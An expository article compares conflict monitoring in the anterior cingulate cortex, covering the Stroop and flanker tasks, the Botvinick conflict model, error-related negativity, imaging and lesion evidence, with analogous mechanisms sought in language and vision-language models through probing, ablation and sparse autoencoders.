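# Conflict monitoring in the brain and in deep learning systems, and the limits of comparing the two

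## The brain structures and model components being compared

Cognitive neuroscientists proposed conflict monitoring to explain how people notice that two responses are competing. On their account, part of the brain measures the competition and passes the measurement on, and the person then concentrates harder on the task. The usual candidate is the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Researchers now give artificial neural networks many of the same laboratory tests they give people. The networks make some of the same mistakes, so researchers have begun to ask whether the networks contain anything like a conflict monitor.

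When adults who can read see the word RED printed in blue ink and are asked for the ink colour, they answer "blue" slightly late and occasionally blurt out "red". The same test can be given to a vision-language model, which is a language model with an added system for encoding images. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, did this with 90 mismatched combinations of word and ink. One of their models, Qwen2-VL-7B (a small open model from 2024), named the ink correctly 60.0% of the time when the instruction simply asked for the ink colour, but only 31.1% of the time when a longer instruction also told it to ignore the written word. Bigger models can do far better. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, gave pairs of coloured words to two larger models from the next generation of the same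 family, and they made no errors.

The person and the small model err in the same direction on the same item. Whether the same mechanism causes both errors depends on how broadly "the same mechanism" is defined.

### The Stroop and flanker tasks

The RED item comes from the Stroop task, named after the American psychologist J. Ridley Stroop. In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) timed 100 students as they named the ink colours of 100 colour words, each printed in a colour that did not match the word, and as they named the same colours on solid squares. They took an average of 63.3 seconds per hundred for the squares and 110.3 seconds for the words, an increase of 74%. Seventy students who read the words aloud and ignored the ink took only 2.3 seconds longer per hundred than they did for words in black, a difference that Stroop did not consider reliable.

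Stroop attributed the lopsided result to training, since people get far more practice at reading colour words than at naming colours. MacLeod's *The Stroop Effect* (2015) describes a later experiment that supports this. Volunteers spent several days learning to call plain white shapes by colour names. As they practised, the shapes began to interfere with naming print colours, and the print colours interfered less with naming the shapes. Interference seems to depend on the relative strength of two habits, and it does not require a written word.

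Stroop's sheets contained no words in matching ink. Modern versions of the task usually show one item at a time and mix congruent and incongruent trials. On a congruent trial, the relevant and distracting cues call for the same response (RED in red ink), and on an incongruent trial they call for different ones (RED in blue ink). The congruency effect is the drop in speed or accuracy on incongruent trials compared with congruent ones.

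The flanker task, which dates from 1974, produces the same effect without any colour words. In the original version the participant presses a lever to one side if the middle letter of a row is H or K, and to the other side if it is S or C. HHHKHHH is congruent, because the surrounding letters call for the same lever as the K. HHHSHHH is incongruent. Many later versions use arrows. In *No evidence for general or food-specific inhibitory control deficits*, a small study of university students, the average response took 446.6 milliseconds on incongruent trials and 401.4 on congruent ones, so the congruency effect was about 45 milliseconds. *Does conflict help or hurt cognitive control?* reports effects of 31 milliseconds for a flanker task and 35 for a Stroop task in the same people. (Stroop's own figures work out at nearly half a second per word. But those participants were working through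 whole sheets, had to correct their mistakes aloud while the watch ran, and had coloured squares as the point of comparison.)

Badre (2024) explains in *Cognitive Control* that the tasks all set a response that suits the current context against one that does not. Below, "conflict" means the simultaneous activation of responses or representations that cannot both be acted on, which for the RED item are "red" and "blue". "Control" means strengthening task-relevant processing over a stronger habit. In the RED example, this is strengthening ink naming over reading.

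### Three parts of the brain

The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) lies where the two hemispheres face each other. It curves around the front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the hemispheres. Research on conflict mostly concerns its upper, or dorsal, part, which some researchers call the midcingulate cortex. Neuroscientists commonly think the ACC detects when responses are competing or a mistake has just happened, and signals that more control is needed.

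The lateral prefrontal cortex covers the outer side of the frontal lobes, in front of the areas that prepare movements. Researchers usually describe it as keeping the current goal active (for example, "name the ink colour") and favouring processing that serves that goal.

The midbrain dopamine neurons sit near the top of the brainstem in two neighbouring clusters, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres run forward to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and to the frontal cortex. In the textbook account, their firing encodes a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person or animal gets and the reward it expected.

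These one-line summaries simplify large and unsettled literatures, and reviewers word them differently. MacLeod gives the ACC a central role in selecting the response and evaluating its accuracy, which is a more active role than detecting competition. Badre treats the medial frontal cortex, the wider area that includes the ACC, as a source of feedback about both errors and conflict, and leaves open whether the two signals come from the same cells. Researchers who want to find a counterpart to the ACC in a model first have to choose which of these functions to look for.

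### Parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a vision-language model does the same with pieces of the image. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, and in a transformer each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. If *h* is the residual stream at one position and *f* is what some component computes, the update is simply

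*h* ← *h* + *f*(*h*).

Nothing overwrites the stream outright. A component can cancel earlier information only by adding something that points the opposite way.

Each layer contains attention heads and small networks called multilayer perceptrons. Attention heads move information between positions, so they can bring details of the image to the position where the answer will appear. Multilayer perceptrons work on one position at a time. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the residual stream as the communication channel between layers. This channel lets a late layer use a result from a much earlier one.

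After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. One complete run from the input to these probabilities is a forward pass. For the RED item, what counts is how "blue" fares against "red", and the arithmetic is short:

log *p*(blue) − log *p*(red) = *z*(blue) − *z*(red).

This difference can shrink on incongruent items even when "blue" always scores highest, so researchers can measure it in models that make no errors. Hu used a closely related measure, the log probability of the correct colour.

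Researchers need such a measure because a forward pass has no reaction time in the human sense. The vectors go through the same layers in the same order whether the item is easy or hard. Where a person slows down by 35 milliseconds, a model can only become less accurate or less certain, unless it runs more forward passes by writing out reasoning before it answers. A congruency effect in milliseconds can therefore be compared with one in percentage points by direction but not by size.

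Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each component computes. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use, so one Stroop item can affect how a model handles the next only through the text and images still in its input and the activations (the momentary values inside the network) computed from them. A person's brain does not separate learning from use in this way, since the connections between neurons can change with every trial.

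Studies in this literature often use probes and ablation to examine a model's internals. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to read a quantity from the model's activations, such as whether the current item is incongruent. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, probing is correlational: a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Ablation goes further by switching off part of the network, typically by setting its activations to zero during the forward pass, to see which abilities suffer.

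The remaining tool, the sparse autoencoder, is used because single activations are often hard to interpret. It is a second network that rewrites a dense pattern of activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. The items are called sparse features because only a handful are active at once, and ideally each one responds to something a person can name. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) traces the method from small models to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic in which researchers found millions of features. Hu used a variant to look for features tied to the colour red and to the word RED. The texts that activated such features most strongly largely mentioned the corresponding colour.

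### Three grades of resemblance

The standard framework for comparing systems made of different materials comes from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who argued that one has to understand any information-processing device at three levels. The computational level covers what the device does and why. In Marr's example, a supermarket cash register adds because the rules of fair billing, such as that the order of the goods does not matter and that a refund cancels a purchase, define addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device does it, for instance by adding ordinary digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts.

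The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr notes that a child doing sums on paper may follow the same algorithm as the cash register, though the two share no parts. The same computation can also be carried out by different algorithms. Marr and a colleague devised two for matching the images from the two eyes. Both rested on the same theory of the task, and evidence from human perception was the main reason for ruling out the first as the brain's algorithm.

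Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's levels to language models. They place the training objective at the top, the model's representations and procedures in the middle, and its artificial neurons and weights at the bottom. They concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, because the weights are both the procedure and what carries it out. A more practical way to compare conflict processing in brains and models is to sort claims into three grades loosely based on Marr's levels: similar behaviour, the same computation, and the same implementation.

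Similar behaviour means that both systems respond alike to the same items. It is what Marr's levels have to explain, rather than one of the levels. The evidence consists of answers and response times, and there is plenty of it for the congruency effect. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports lower accuracy on incongruent items in every model it covers. But a model can share the congruency effect with people and lack the asymmetry that made Stroop's result interesting. In people, words disturb colour naming far more than the reverse. In the 2025 paper, 37 of 43 models did about equally well on Stroop items whether the task was to report the word or the colour, while most of the models that Teker and colleagues tested leaned strongly towards the word.

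Similar behaviour does not reveal what produced it. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. In a person that would look like carelessness, but the likelier explanation for the model is that the number 30 appears more often in text. MacLeod describes an older example from the Stroop task, a neural network model by Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland. In this model, practice strengthens one pathway for words and another for colours, and the stronger pathway interferes with the weaker. The model reproduces many of the main human findings, although it has no component that measures conflict. The congruency effect alone is therefore not evidence of a conflict monitor, in a model or in a person.

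A more demanding claim is that both systems perform the same computation, meaning that they compute the same quantity and use it for the same purpose, whatever they are made of. This is also what a functional parallel means. For the RED item, a conflict monitor would need an internal quantity that is high when "red" and "blue" are both active and low when word and ink agree. The quantity would have to follow the same pattern for GREEN in pink, and it should not merely track how unfamiliar or hard to see the item is. Researchers can look for it with a probe in a model and with brain recordings in a person.

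Besides finding the quantity, researchers must show that it strengthens the processing of ink color relative to the processing of the word, which only an intervention can test. In models, the obvious intervention is ablation. In animals, neuroscientists can switch chosen neurons on or off with light, but in people they often have to rely on the effects of brain damage. Ku and colleagues distinguish correlational from causal evidence in both brains and models.

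The absence of a congruency effect in accuracy also does not show that a system lacks a conflict monitor. A system could measure conflict and respond to it so effectively that it names every ink colour correctly. The two error-free models in Hu's experiment might work this way, or they might represent ink colour so strongly that no competition arises. Their perfect scores are consistent with either explanation.

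To share an implementation, two systems must carry out the same computation using comparable parts in a comparable arrangement. For the ACC, this claim needs anatomical evidence of a distinct region that receives signals about competing responses and sends its output to the region that maintains the goal. For a model, the evidence would have to come from tracing which heads and layers write the conflict quantity into the residual stream and which ones read it. A transformer might well compute this quantity in fragments across twenty layers, without separate parts for measuring conflict and holding the goal. It would then share a computation with the brain but not an implementation. For many purposes that difference would not matter, but it matters when someone relies on the parts being comparable, for example to predict that damage to one component of a model will have the same effects as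 damage to the ACC.

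## How conflict monitoring works in the anterior cingulate theory

Anyone looking for a conflict monitor in a language model needs to know what a conflict monitor computes. Most later work starts from the answer in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001). At the time, psychologists could describe what cognitive control does once it is under way, but they could not explain what turns it up or down. Their theories treated control as a homunculus, a little person inside the head who "just knows" when to step in.

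People adjust their control during a task. In the Stroop task, interference is larger on the first one or two trials of a block than on later trials. People also slow down after mistakes, and they need less control as they practise a hard task. So some process must track how much control the task currently needs.

Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex monitors conflict between mental processes. If control serves to prevent these processes from interfering with one another, any remaining interference indicates too little control. A system can measure interference without information about the task or the correct answer, much as a thermostat can control a boiler from the room's temperature alone.

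The idea of conflict monitoring predates the 2001 paper by Botvinick and colleagues. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne suggested in 1960 that conflict makes people shift their attention in ways that relieve it. Norman and Shallice (1986) described a supervisory system that intervenes when routine selection among competing actions breaks down. Soar, an artificial intelligence architecture from 1987, starts a new round of problem solving when it reaches an impasse, for example because it has selected two incompatible rules at once. Most of these earlier researchers assumed conflict monitoring because it solved a design problem. Botvinick and colleagues also had evidence from brain scans that the ACC was active during conflict.

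### The Stroop network

The theory uses an existing model of the Stroop task, which Cohen and Huston published in 1994 as a successor to the model by Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland. It is a small network of units, each with a single number called its activation. Activity in one unit raises activity in another through excitatory connections and lowers it through inhibitory ones.

Suppose the item is the word RED in blue ink. The unit for the word "red" comes on in one pathway and the unit for blue ink in the other. Each excites the response unit for its own colour name, but the word does so more strongly. PsyNeuLink's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, a runnable version of the model, has a connection strength of 2.5 from word to response and 1.5 from colour to response. With nothing else in the network, the response would be "red".

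Two task units, one for colour naming and one for word reading, prevent this. Before the item appears, the modeller switches on the colour-naming unit, which represents the instruction. This unit excites the units in the colour pathway, which helps the ink colour compete with the word. In the model, "control" is this extra input.

The two response units also inhibit each other, so the more active one tends to suppress the other. On a congruent item, both pathways support the same response, and the other unit stays nearly inactive. On an incongruent item, both response units are active for a while, and the correct one takes longer to become dominant. The network runs in small time steps, called cycles, and the number of cycles it needs to reach a response represents reaction time.

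All of this existed before 2001, when Botvinick and colleagues added one more unit, which takes input from the response units and has a value equal to the conflict between them.

### Measuring the conflict

In the network, two responses conflict when their units inhibit each other and are both active. To turn this into a number, the authors borrowed a formula from the physicist John Hopfield, who had used it in 1982 to describe the energy of a neural network:

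*E* = −∑ᵢ∑ⱼ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ

Here *E* is the energy, *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the activations of units *i* and *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. The sums run over the units of interest, which in these simulations are the response units. An inhibitory connection has a negative *w*, so the minus sign makes conflict positive.

With only two response units the formula becomes very simple. As Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, point out, it is just the product of the two activations, scaled by the strength of the inhibition between them. (Strictly, the double sum counts the pair twice. That doubles every value and makes no difference to any comparison, so the figures below count it once.)

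In a made-up example, midway through the trial with RED in blue ink, "blue" has an activation of 0.6 and "red" has 0.5, and they inhibit each other with a strength of 1. The conflict is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.30. On an easier trial, "blue" has 0.9 and "red" has 0.05, so the conflict is 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.045. The total activation is similar (1.1 and 0.95), but the conflict is nearly seven times as high in the first trial because the activation is split almost evenly. If "red" were completely inactive, the conflict would be zero no matter how active "blue" was.

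Botvinick and colleagues wanted a measure that met three conditions from Berlyne's work: conflict should rise with the activation of the competitors, rise with their number, and be greatest when they are equally active. The choice of formula matters because these conditions can work against each other. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, a reply to Roelofs (2020), gives the example of one pair of units with activations of 0.3 each and another with activations of 0.1 and 0.9. The first pair is evenly matched and the second has a clear winner, but the product of the activations is 0.09 for both because the units in the first pair are only weakly active.

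Conflict can also be measured in other ways. Berlyne multiplied the average activation by the entropy, a measure of how evenly the activation is spread. Pomerleau (1992) trained a neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. On an ordinary road, the network's output formed a single smooth hump around one steering direction. At a fork, both roads' directions were activated and the output no longer fitted a single hump, so the size of the misfit could signal that the network needed outside guidance. Botvinick and colleagues left open which measure the brain uses. One biologically plausible option requires no multiplication. If competing neurons excite a shared pool of inhibitory neurons, the pool will be unusually active whenever several competitors are active together, and the ACC could respond to the pool's activity.

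The measure also works for tasks that have no distractor. When people have to complete a word beginning FI, the letters activate FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE at once, all of them acceptable. In a simulation of this task, an existing model of word reading showed much more energy, for longer, than when it received the whole word. Conflict should also arise when people must produce a verb for a noun. Someone who is given the noun "bell" and answers "hear" has probably had to suppress "ring" first, so conflict should be higher than for someone who answers "ring". In an imaging study by Barch and colleagues, the ACC was more active when people produced the weaker associate.

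### From conflict to the next trial's control

In their first set of simulations, Botvinick and colleagues only measured conflict. In the second they let the measurement change how the model handled the next trial, using this equation:

*C*(*t* + 1) = λ*C*(*t*) + (1 − λ)(α*E*(*t*) + β)

*C*(*t*) is the strength of control on trial *t*, *E*(*t*) is the conflict on that trial, and *C*(*t* + 1) is the strength of control on the next. In the Stroop model, *C* is the input to the colour-naming unit and is limited to values between 0.5 and 1. The scaling parameter α sets how strongly conflict affects control, and β sets the level that control would drift towards if there were no conflict. The parameter λ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much control carries over from one trial to the next. If λ is close to 1, control changes slowly and reflects many past trials.

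To continue the example, suppose that control is now at 0.75 and that λ = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 0.4 (again, invented values). After the trial with a conflict of 0.30, control becomes

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × (2 × 0.30 + 0.4) = 0.875.

After the trial with a conflict of 0.045, it becomes

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × (2 × 0.045 + 0.4) = 0.62.

So control can go down as well as up. With these settings, it stays constant when conflict is 0.175 and falls when conflict is lower. This solves the puzzle about practice, because a task produces less conflict as it becomes easier, and control then falls without any decision to reduce it.

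The signal in this loop carries only the amount of conflict. It does not determine that the model should attend to colour, because the modeller has already chosen the colour-naming unit as the one to strengthen. Botvinick and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that a monitor with access to the location of a conflict could in principle also help to choose the kind of control. In the model they built, a homunculus is no longer needed to decide how hard to concentrate, but something outside the loop must still decide what to concentrate on.

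### Three effects from one loop

The best-known prediction is the congruency sequence effect, a smaller congruency effect after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one. Gratton, Coles and Donchin first reported it in 1992, using the flanker task, and according to *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* (2026), researchers have since replicated it many times in various conflict tasks. The loop produces this effect because an incongruent trial creates conflict, which strengthens control and reduces the distractors' influence on the next trial. The person then responds faster if that trial is incongruent, but a little more slowly if it is congruent, because distractors that point to the correct answer now help less. This explanation is called "conflict adaptation", though many authors use the term for the effect itself.

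To test whether the mechanism would do this, Botvinick and colleagues added the loop to an existing model of the flanker task. Control concentrated attention on the middle letter, from an even spread over three positions at the weakest setting to all of it on the centre at the strongest. The model reproduced the pattern in Gratton's data for both speed and errors.

The same loop predicts less interference when incongruent trials are frequent. Tzelgov, Henik and Berger had shown this effect in 1992 by mixing Stroop items with neutral ones. Interference, measured as the extra time for incongruent trials over neutral ones, was smaller when 37.5% of the trials were incongruent than when 12.5% were. In the model, frequent conflict keeps raising control before it can decay. With the illustrative settings above, a constant conflict of 0.30 would eventually raise control to its maximum of 1, while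 a constant conflict of 0.045 would let it fall to its minimum. In the full model, control ends up between these extremes because stronger control also reduces the conflict that raises it.

The third effect is that people become slower and more accurate for a few trials after a mistake. Errors tend to involve a lot of conflict, so the loop should react to them. The simulation used a model of a simple two-choice task in which control meant responding more cautiously. A priming unit pushes both responses part of the way towards the threshold before the stimulus arrives, which makes responses faster but more error-prone. Conflict lowered this priming, so the model slowed down after errors and made fewer of them. With the same settings, it also reproduced the subtler finding that people's reaction times on neighbouring correct trials tend to be similar.

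One equation covers all three effects, but its settings were chosen separately for each task. λ was 0.5 for the flanker task, 0.95 for the Stroop task and 0.75 for the two-choice task. At 0.5, a trial's influence halves with every new trial, and at 0.95 it takes 13 or 14 trials to halve. The effect of control in each task was also chosen by hand, and α was made negative for the two-choice task so that conflict would reduce the priming. The paper reports that the general patterns did not depend on exact settings. The simulations show that a conflict loop is sufficient to produce these effects, which is also how the paper puts it, but a different mechanism could still be producing them in people.

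### Why the brain reacts to mistakes

The error-related negativity (ERN) is a brain potential measured at the scalp that peaks roughly 100 milliseconds after a mistaken response. Its most likely source is the ACC. The obvious interpretation is that it comes from an error detector, which compares the person's response with the correct one, though such a detector would need to have the correct response available while the person is making the wrong one.

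Yeung and colleagues showed how a signal like this could arise without any comparison. Their model of the flanker task contains random noise, which sometimes pushes the wrong response over the threshold before the network has properly processed the letters. After the response, the letters continue to excite the network, and attention to the middle letter keeps building. The correct response unit therefore becomes active while the wrong one is still active, and the product of their activations rises sharply for a short time.

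They ran the model for ten sets of 1,000 trials, with each cycle standing for 16 milliseconds. The difference in conflict between error and correct trials appeared around the time of the response and peaked five cycles (80 milliseconds) later. This timing is close to that of the real ERN. They had taken nearly all the model's settings from earlier work on behaviour and brain imaging, and had not tuned them to the scalp recordings.

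Human behaviour fits the theory. People often correct a mistake within 20 milliseconds of making it, even when told not to, which is too fast for them to have noticed the error and started again. Gehring and Fencsik (1999) recorded muscle activity in both hands during a flanker task and found that the ERN occurred when the incorrect and correct hands were both active.

Critics had made the seemingly serious objection that if the ERN reflects conflict, difficult trials with correct answers should also produce one, and they generally do not. The simulation suggests that conflict on correct trials comes before the response, earlier than the critics had looked. By the time the person presses the key, the correct unit is already suppressing its rival. Yeung and colleagues therefore linked conflict on correct trials to an earlier scalp potential, the N2.

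A second objection concerned a finding by Scheffers and Coles (2000) that the ERN is larger after mistakes on congruent trials than on incongruent ones. This seems to contradict the theory, since incongruent trials are supposed to produce more conflict, but the model reproduces it. After a mistake on HHH, every letter supports the correct response, so that response builds up quickly and conflicts strongly with the mistaken one. After a mistake on SHS, the flanking letters hold the correct response back, so the conflict is weaker. Few people would have guessed this from the verbal theory, and it is probably the best argument for having a working model.

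The ERN can still be related to error detection. In the model, conflict after a response occurs almost exclusively on error trials, and Yeung and colleagues found that a simple check for this conflict could catch errors about as reliably as people do. In one experiment, young adults reported 79% of their errors when they had one second to do so. The model is still in use. *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* (2025) reports simulations with a lightly modified version.

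Conflict monitoring does not explain all ACC activity. A similar potential appears when people receive a signal that they have just made a mistake, when it is hard to see which responses are competing. The ACC also responds to pain. Botvinick and colleagues concluded that conflict monitoring is probably one of several related functions of the ACC, all of which detect when the current way of doing things is going badly.

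### The founding brain scans

Carter, his co-authors on the 2001 paper and one other colleague had already tested in 1998 whether the ACC responds to conflict or only to errors. They scanned 13 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity. Participants saw letters in pairs and pressed one key for an A followed by an X and another key for any other pair. Since 70% of the pairs were A then X, people came to expect an X after every A, and seeing an X drew them towards the first key. Pairs such as A then Y, or B then X, therefore produced conflict. People made errors on a little over 6% of these pairs, compared with less than 2% of the others.

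To get enough mistakes to analyse, the researchers also ran blocks in which they deleted 90% of the pixels in each letter, and errors rose from 2.5% to 29.8%. The ACC was more active when people made mistakes. In the blocks with intact letters, it was also more active on high-conflict pairs that people got right, which should not happen if the ACC only detects errors. Botvinick and colleagues stress that both increases occurred in the same part of the ACC.

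A region could also be active during conflict because it applies control, which was the more common view of the ACC at the time. *Parsing executive processes* (Carter, Macdonald and colleagues, 2000) tested the two ideas against each other by giving people Stroop items in blocks where incongruent trials were either frequent or rare. When incongruent trials are frequent, people concentrate hard on the ink and control is strong. When they are rare, people concentrate less and the word interferes more. The ACC should therefore respond most to incongruent trials in the frequent blocks if it applies control, and in the rare blocks if it detects conflict. Its activity on incongruent trials was higher when they were rare, as the conflict-detection account predicts.

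A 1999 flanker experiment supported the same conclusion at the level of single trials. ACC activity on an incongruent trial was higher if the previous trial was congruent. Supporters of the older view could reply that the ACC applies a last-minute burst of control within the trial, which is needed most when people are unprepared. Botvinick and colleagues conceded that the scans do not rule this out, but they objected that it requires two control systems, one for preparation and one for last-minute bursts, and that they knew of no independent evidence for the second.

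These experiments concern what activates the ACC, but the theory also requires ACC activity to be followed by more control. Kerns and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, in which 23 people did the Stroop task with a new item every three seconds and 30% of the items incongruent. Other researchers had argued that the congruency sequence effect in the flanker task might come from repeated stimuli, so Kerns and colleagues analysed only trials on which both the word and the colour differed from those on the previous trial.

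People still named the ink 56 milliseconds faster on an incongruent trial if the previous trial had also been incongruent. Response times on congruent trials differed by only 1.4 milliseconds, although the theory predicts that they should be slower after an incongruent trial. The paper attributes this to a matching word giving little help in the Stroop task, which leaves little help to lose.

They then divided the incongruent trials that followed other incongruent trials into a faster half and a slower half. ACC activity had been higher on the trials that preceded the faster ones. A region in the right lateral prefrontal cortex was also more active during the faster trials, and higher ACC activity on a conflict or error trial was followed by higher activity in this region on the next trial. This link remained after the researchers controlled for activity in a temporal lobe region that also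 responds to the task, which makes a general rise and fall in brain activity a less likely explanation.

The theory predicts this sequence of conflict in the ACC, then prefrontal activity, then better performance, but the sequence does not show that each step causes the next. Kerns and colleagues acknowledged that a third region might drive both the ACC and the prefrontal cortex, and that nobody knew how a signal from the ACC would recruit control. The signal might travel directly or through the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that sends noradrenaline to much of the brain. Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024) observe in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* that the wider case for the ACC also rests largely on correlational imaging.

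### What a conflict monitor must contain

The 2001 model can be used to define a conflict monitor in any system, whether or not it is right about the ACC. The system must have competing responses, a measurement of how strongly they compete, a route from that measurement to whatever applies control, and a resulting adjustment that strengthens task-relevant processing.

A system can have some of these parts without the rest, as early versions of the model did. The network by Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland had only the competing responses. The first simulations of 2001 added a unit that measured conflict, but its output was not connected to the rest of the network. The unit became active on every incongruent trial, so an observer recording from it would have found an excellent signal of conflict, even though the network never used it.

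## How well the evidence supports a conflict monitor in the anterior cingulate

*Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* calls conflict monitoring arguably the most frequently cited explanation of the congruency sequence effect. But researchers have challenged the behavioural and brain-scan evidence for it, as well as the idea of a conflict monitor itself. Studies of brain damage and of single neurons test the theory more directly, with mixed results.

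### Learning and memory in the sequence effect

In *Evidence against conflict monitoring and adaptation*, Schmidt (2018) argues that the main behavioural effects come from ordinary learning and memory. People respond faster when they can repeat a response they have recently or often made to the same item, and most conflict tasks accidentally allow this more often on some trials than on others.

Suppose a flanker task uses two letters, giving four items (HHH, SSS, HSH and SHS). People take 600 milliseconds on congruent items and 650 on incongruent ones, but respond 40 milliseconds faster when an item exactly repeats the previous one. After HHH, half of the congruent items are exact repeats, so the congruent average falls to 580 and the congruency effect is 70 milliseconds. After HSH, half of the incongruent items are exact repeats, so the incongruent average falls to 630 and the effect is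 30 milliseconds. These invented figures produce a large congruency sequence effect without anyone concentrating harder.

Mayr, Awh and Laurey found in 2003 that the sequence effect disappeared when they removed exact repetitions from their data (described in Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues, 2014, *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0*). Kerns and colleagues avoided this problem in their brain-imaging study by analysing only trials with a new word and a new colour. But 70% of their items were congruent, so people could have learned to predict the colour from the word. With four colours and random pairing, the word RED would appear in red a quarter of the time. When experimenters raise this to half or more, people learn to use the word as a clue to the answer.

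The same kind of learning could explain why interference shrinks when incongruent trials are frequent. If PURPLE usually appears in green, people learn to answer "green" when they see it. Schmidt compared words that predicted a response equally well but differed in how often they appeared in an incongruent color, and found no difference between them. In another experiment, he varied how often conflict occurred across a whole block and measured the effect on separate items whose words did not predict the response. Interference shrank when conflict was frequent, but this effect disappeared when he added pauses to some trials so that both kinds of block ran at the same pace. He concluded that people had been learning the rhythm of the task.

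Defenders reply that people may adjust their attention only when there is nothing easier to learn. Bugg and Hutchison found some support for this when they made the distracting words poor predictors of the answer. In one small sample, the effect carried over to new words, which people had no chance to associate with a response. Schmidt objects that this result was only marginally significant.

*Measuring adaptive control in conflict tasks* presents "a consensus view among opposing theorists" on how to measure four indices of adaptive control, including the congruency sequence effect. A clean test of the sequence effect must prevent any feature of one trial from recurring on the next, and it must stop the distractor from predicting the response. Schmidt describes one solution, which is to alternate between two sets of items, such as arrows that point left or right on one trial and up or down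 on the next. With only two options in each set, half of the trials can be congruent without the distractor predicting the response. To test the effects of frequent conflict, experimenters can vary how often conflict occurs in one set of items and measure interference on another.

Schmidt himself helped show that the sequence effect can survive such controls. In *Congruency Sequence Effects without Feature Integration or Contingency Learning Confounds*, Schmidt and Weissman (2014) found robust effects in two experiments in which the distractor appeared shortly before the target.

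Duthoo and colleagues published their own test the same year, four years before Schmidt's updated review. They called it version 3.0 because an earlier version had removed repeated features but not the predictive distractors. Twenty-four students did a Stroop task with six colours, in which each word appeared equally often in its own colour and in one other colour, and no word or colour recurred on the next trial. The congruency effect was 121 milliseconds after congruent trials and 99 after incongruent ones. In a task with words printed over pictures, it was 179 and 155. A flanker task showed no sequence effect at first (35 and 37 milliseconds), but a new group of 24 students showed one on the same task (44 and 24). The sequence effect was larger (104 and 67) when the flanking letters appeared a quarter of a second before the target.

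So learning and repetition cannot be the whole explanation, but whether conflict adaptation explains the rest is less clear. Judging by the averages from the Stroop task, people were about 32 milliseconds slower on congruent trials after conflict and about 10 milliseconds slower on incongruent trials. The theory predicts that people will be faster on incongruent trials after conflict, as they were in the study by Kerns and colleagues. Duthoo and colleagues point out that people also slow down generally after conflict, which could hide the improvement.

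Schmidt has a more serious objection. In some of the controlled experiments, the congruency effect reversed after an incongruent trial, so that people were faster when the distractor and the target disagreed. Attention cannot explain this reversal, because ignoring the distractor completely would only reduce the effect to zero. One alternative is that people expect the next trial to be the same type as the last, so after an incongruent trial they see a left-pointing distractor and prepare to press right. This explanation requires memory for the type of trial, but not a conflict monitor. Tomat, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Adjustments of selective attention to response conflict*, add that some confounds remained even in the improved designs.

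### Stroop performance after brain damage

If the ACC detects conflict and people need this signal to do the Stroop task, damage to the ACC should make them worse at it. Cipolotti and colleagues tested this in 176 patients with a tumour or stroke confined to one side of the brain. The damage was frontal in 102 patients and further back in 74, but the statistics for the Stroop comparison imply that it included only about 113 of them. The patients had two minutes to name the ink colours of 112 colour words, each printed in a different colour from the one it named.

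Patients with left frontal damage did worse than healthy people and patients whose damage was right frontal or further back. The researchers then mapped which damaged locations went with low scores. A stroke often destroys several neighbouring areas that share a blood supply, and only one of them may matter for the task, so their statistical model separated locations that tend to be damaged together from locations whose damage went with poor performance.

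Stroop scores depended on areas on the outer side of the left frontal lobe and in the temporal lobe, and there was no sign that the ACC mattered. The researchers also compared how well damage in different areas predicted Stroop scores, using a measure on which lower is better. The result was 6.37 for the areas they had identified, 12.16 for the ACC, and 13.27 for the two together, so adding the ACC made the prediction worse. The method could detect effects in this part of the brain, because patients' performance in listing words beginning with S did depend on the medial frontal cortex, including part of the ACC.

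The theory's defenders have two replies. First, all the damage was on one side, so the ACC on the other side may have been enough. But damage on one side impaired the word-listing task, which weakens this reply but doesn't refute it. Second, the test had no congruent items and produced a single score for the whole sheet, so it could not show whether patients adjusted their control from one trial to the next, which is what the theory is about.

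Cipolotti and colleagues answer that performance should suffer whether the ACC applies control or only adjusts it. The 2001 equation supports this. With the illustrative settings from the previous section, control falls to its minimum when the conflict term stays at zero, so a patient without a working monitor should struggle with a sheet of only incongruent words. To avoid this prediction, defenders of the monitor need another source of control, such as the instruction to name the ink, which applies throughout the two minutes. That addition is reasonable, but it makes the monitor less important.

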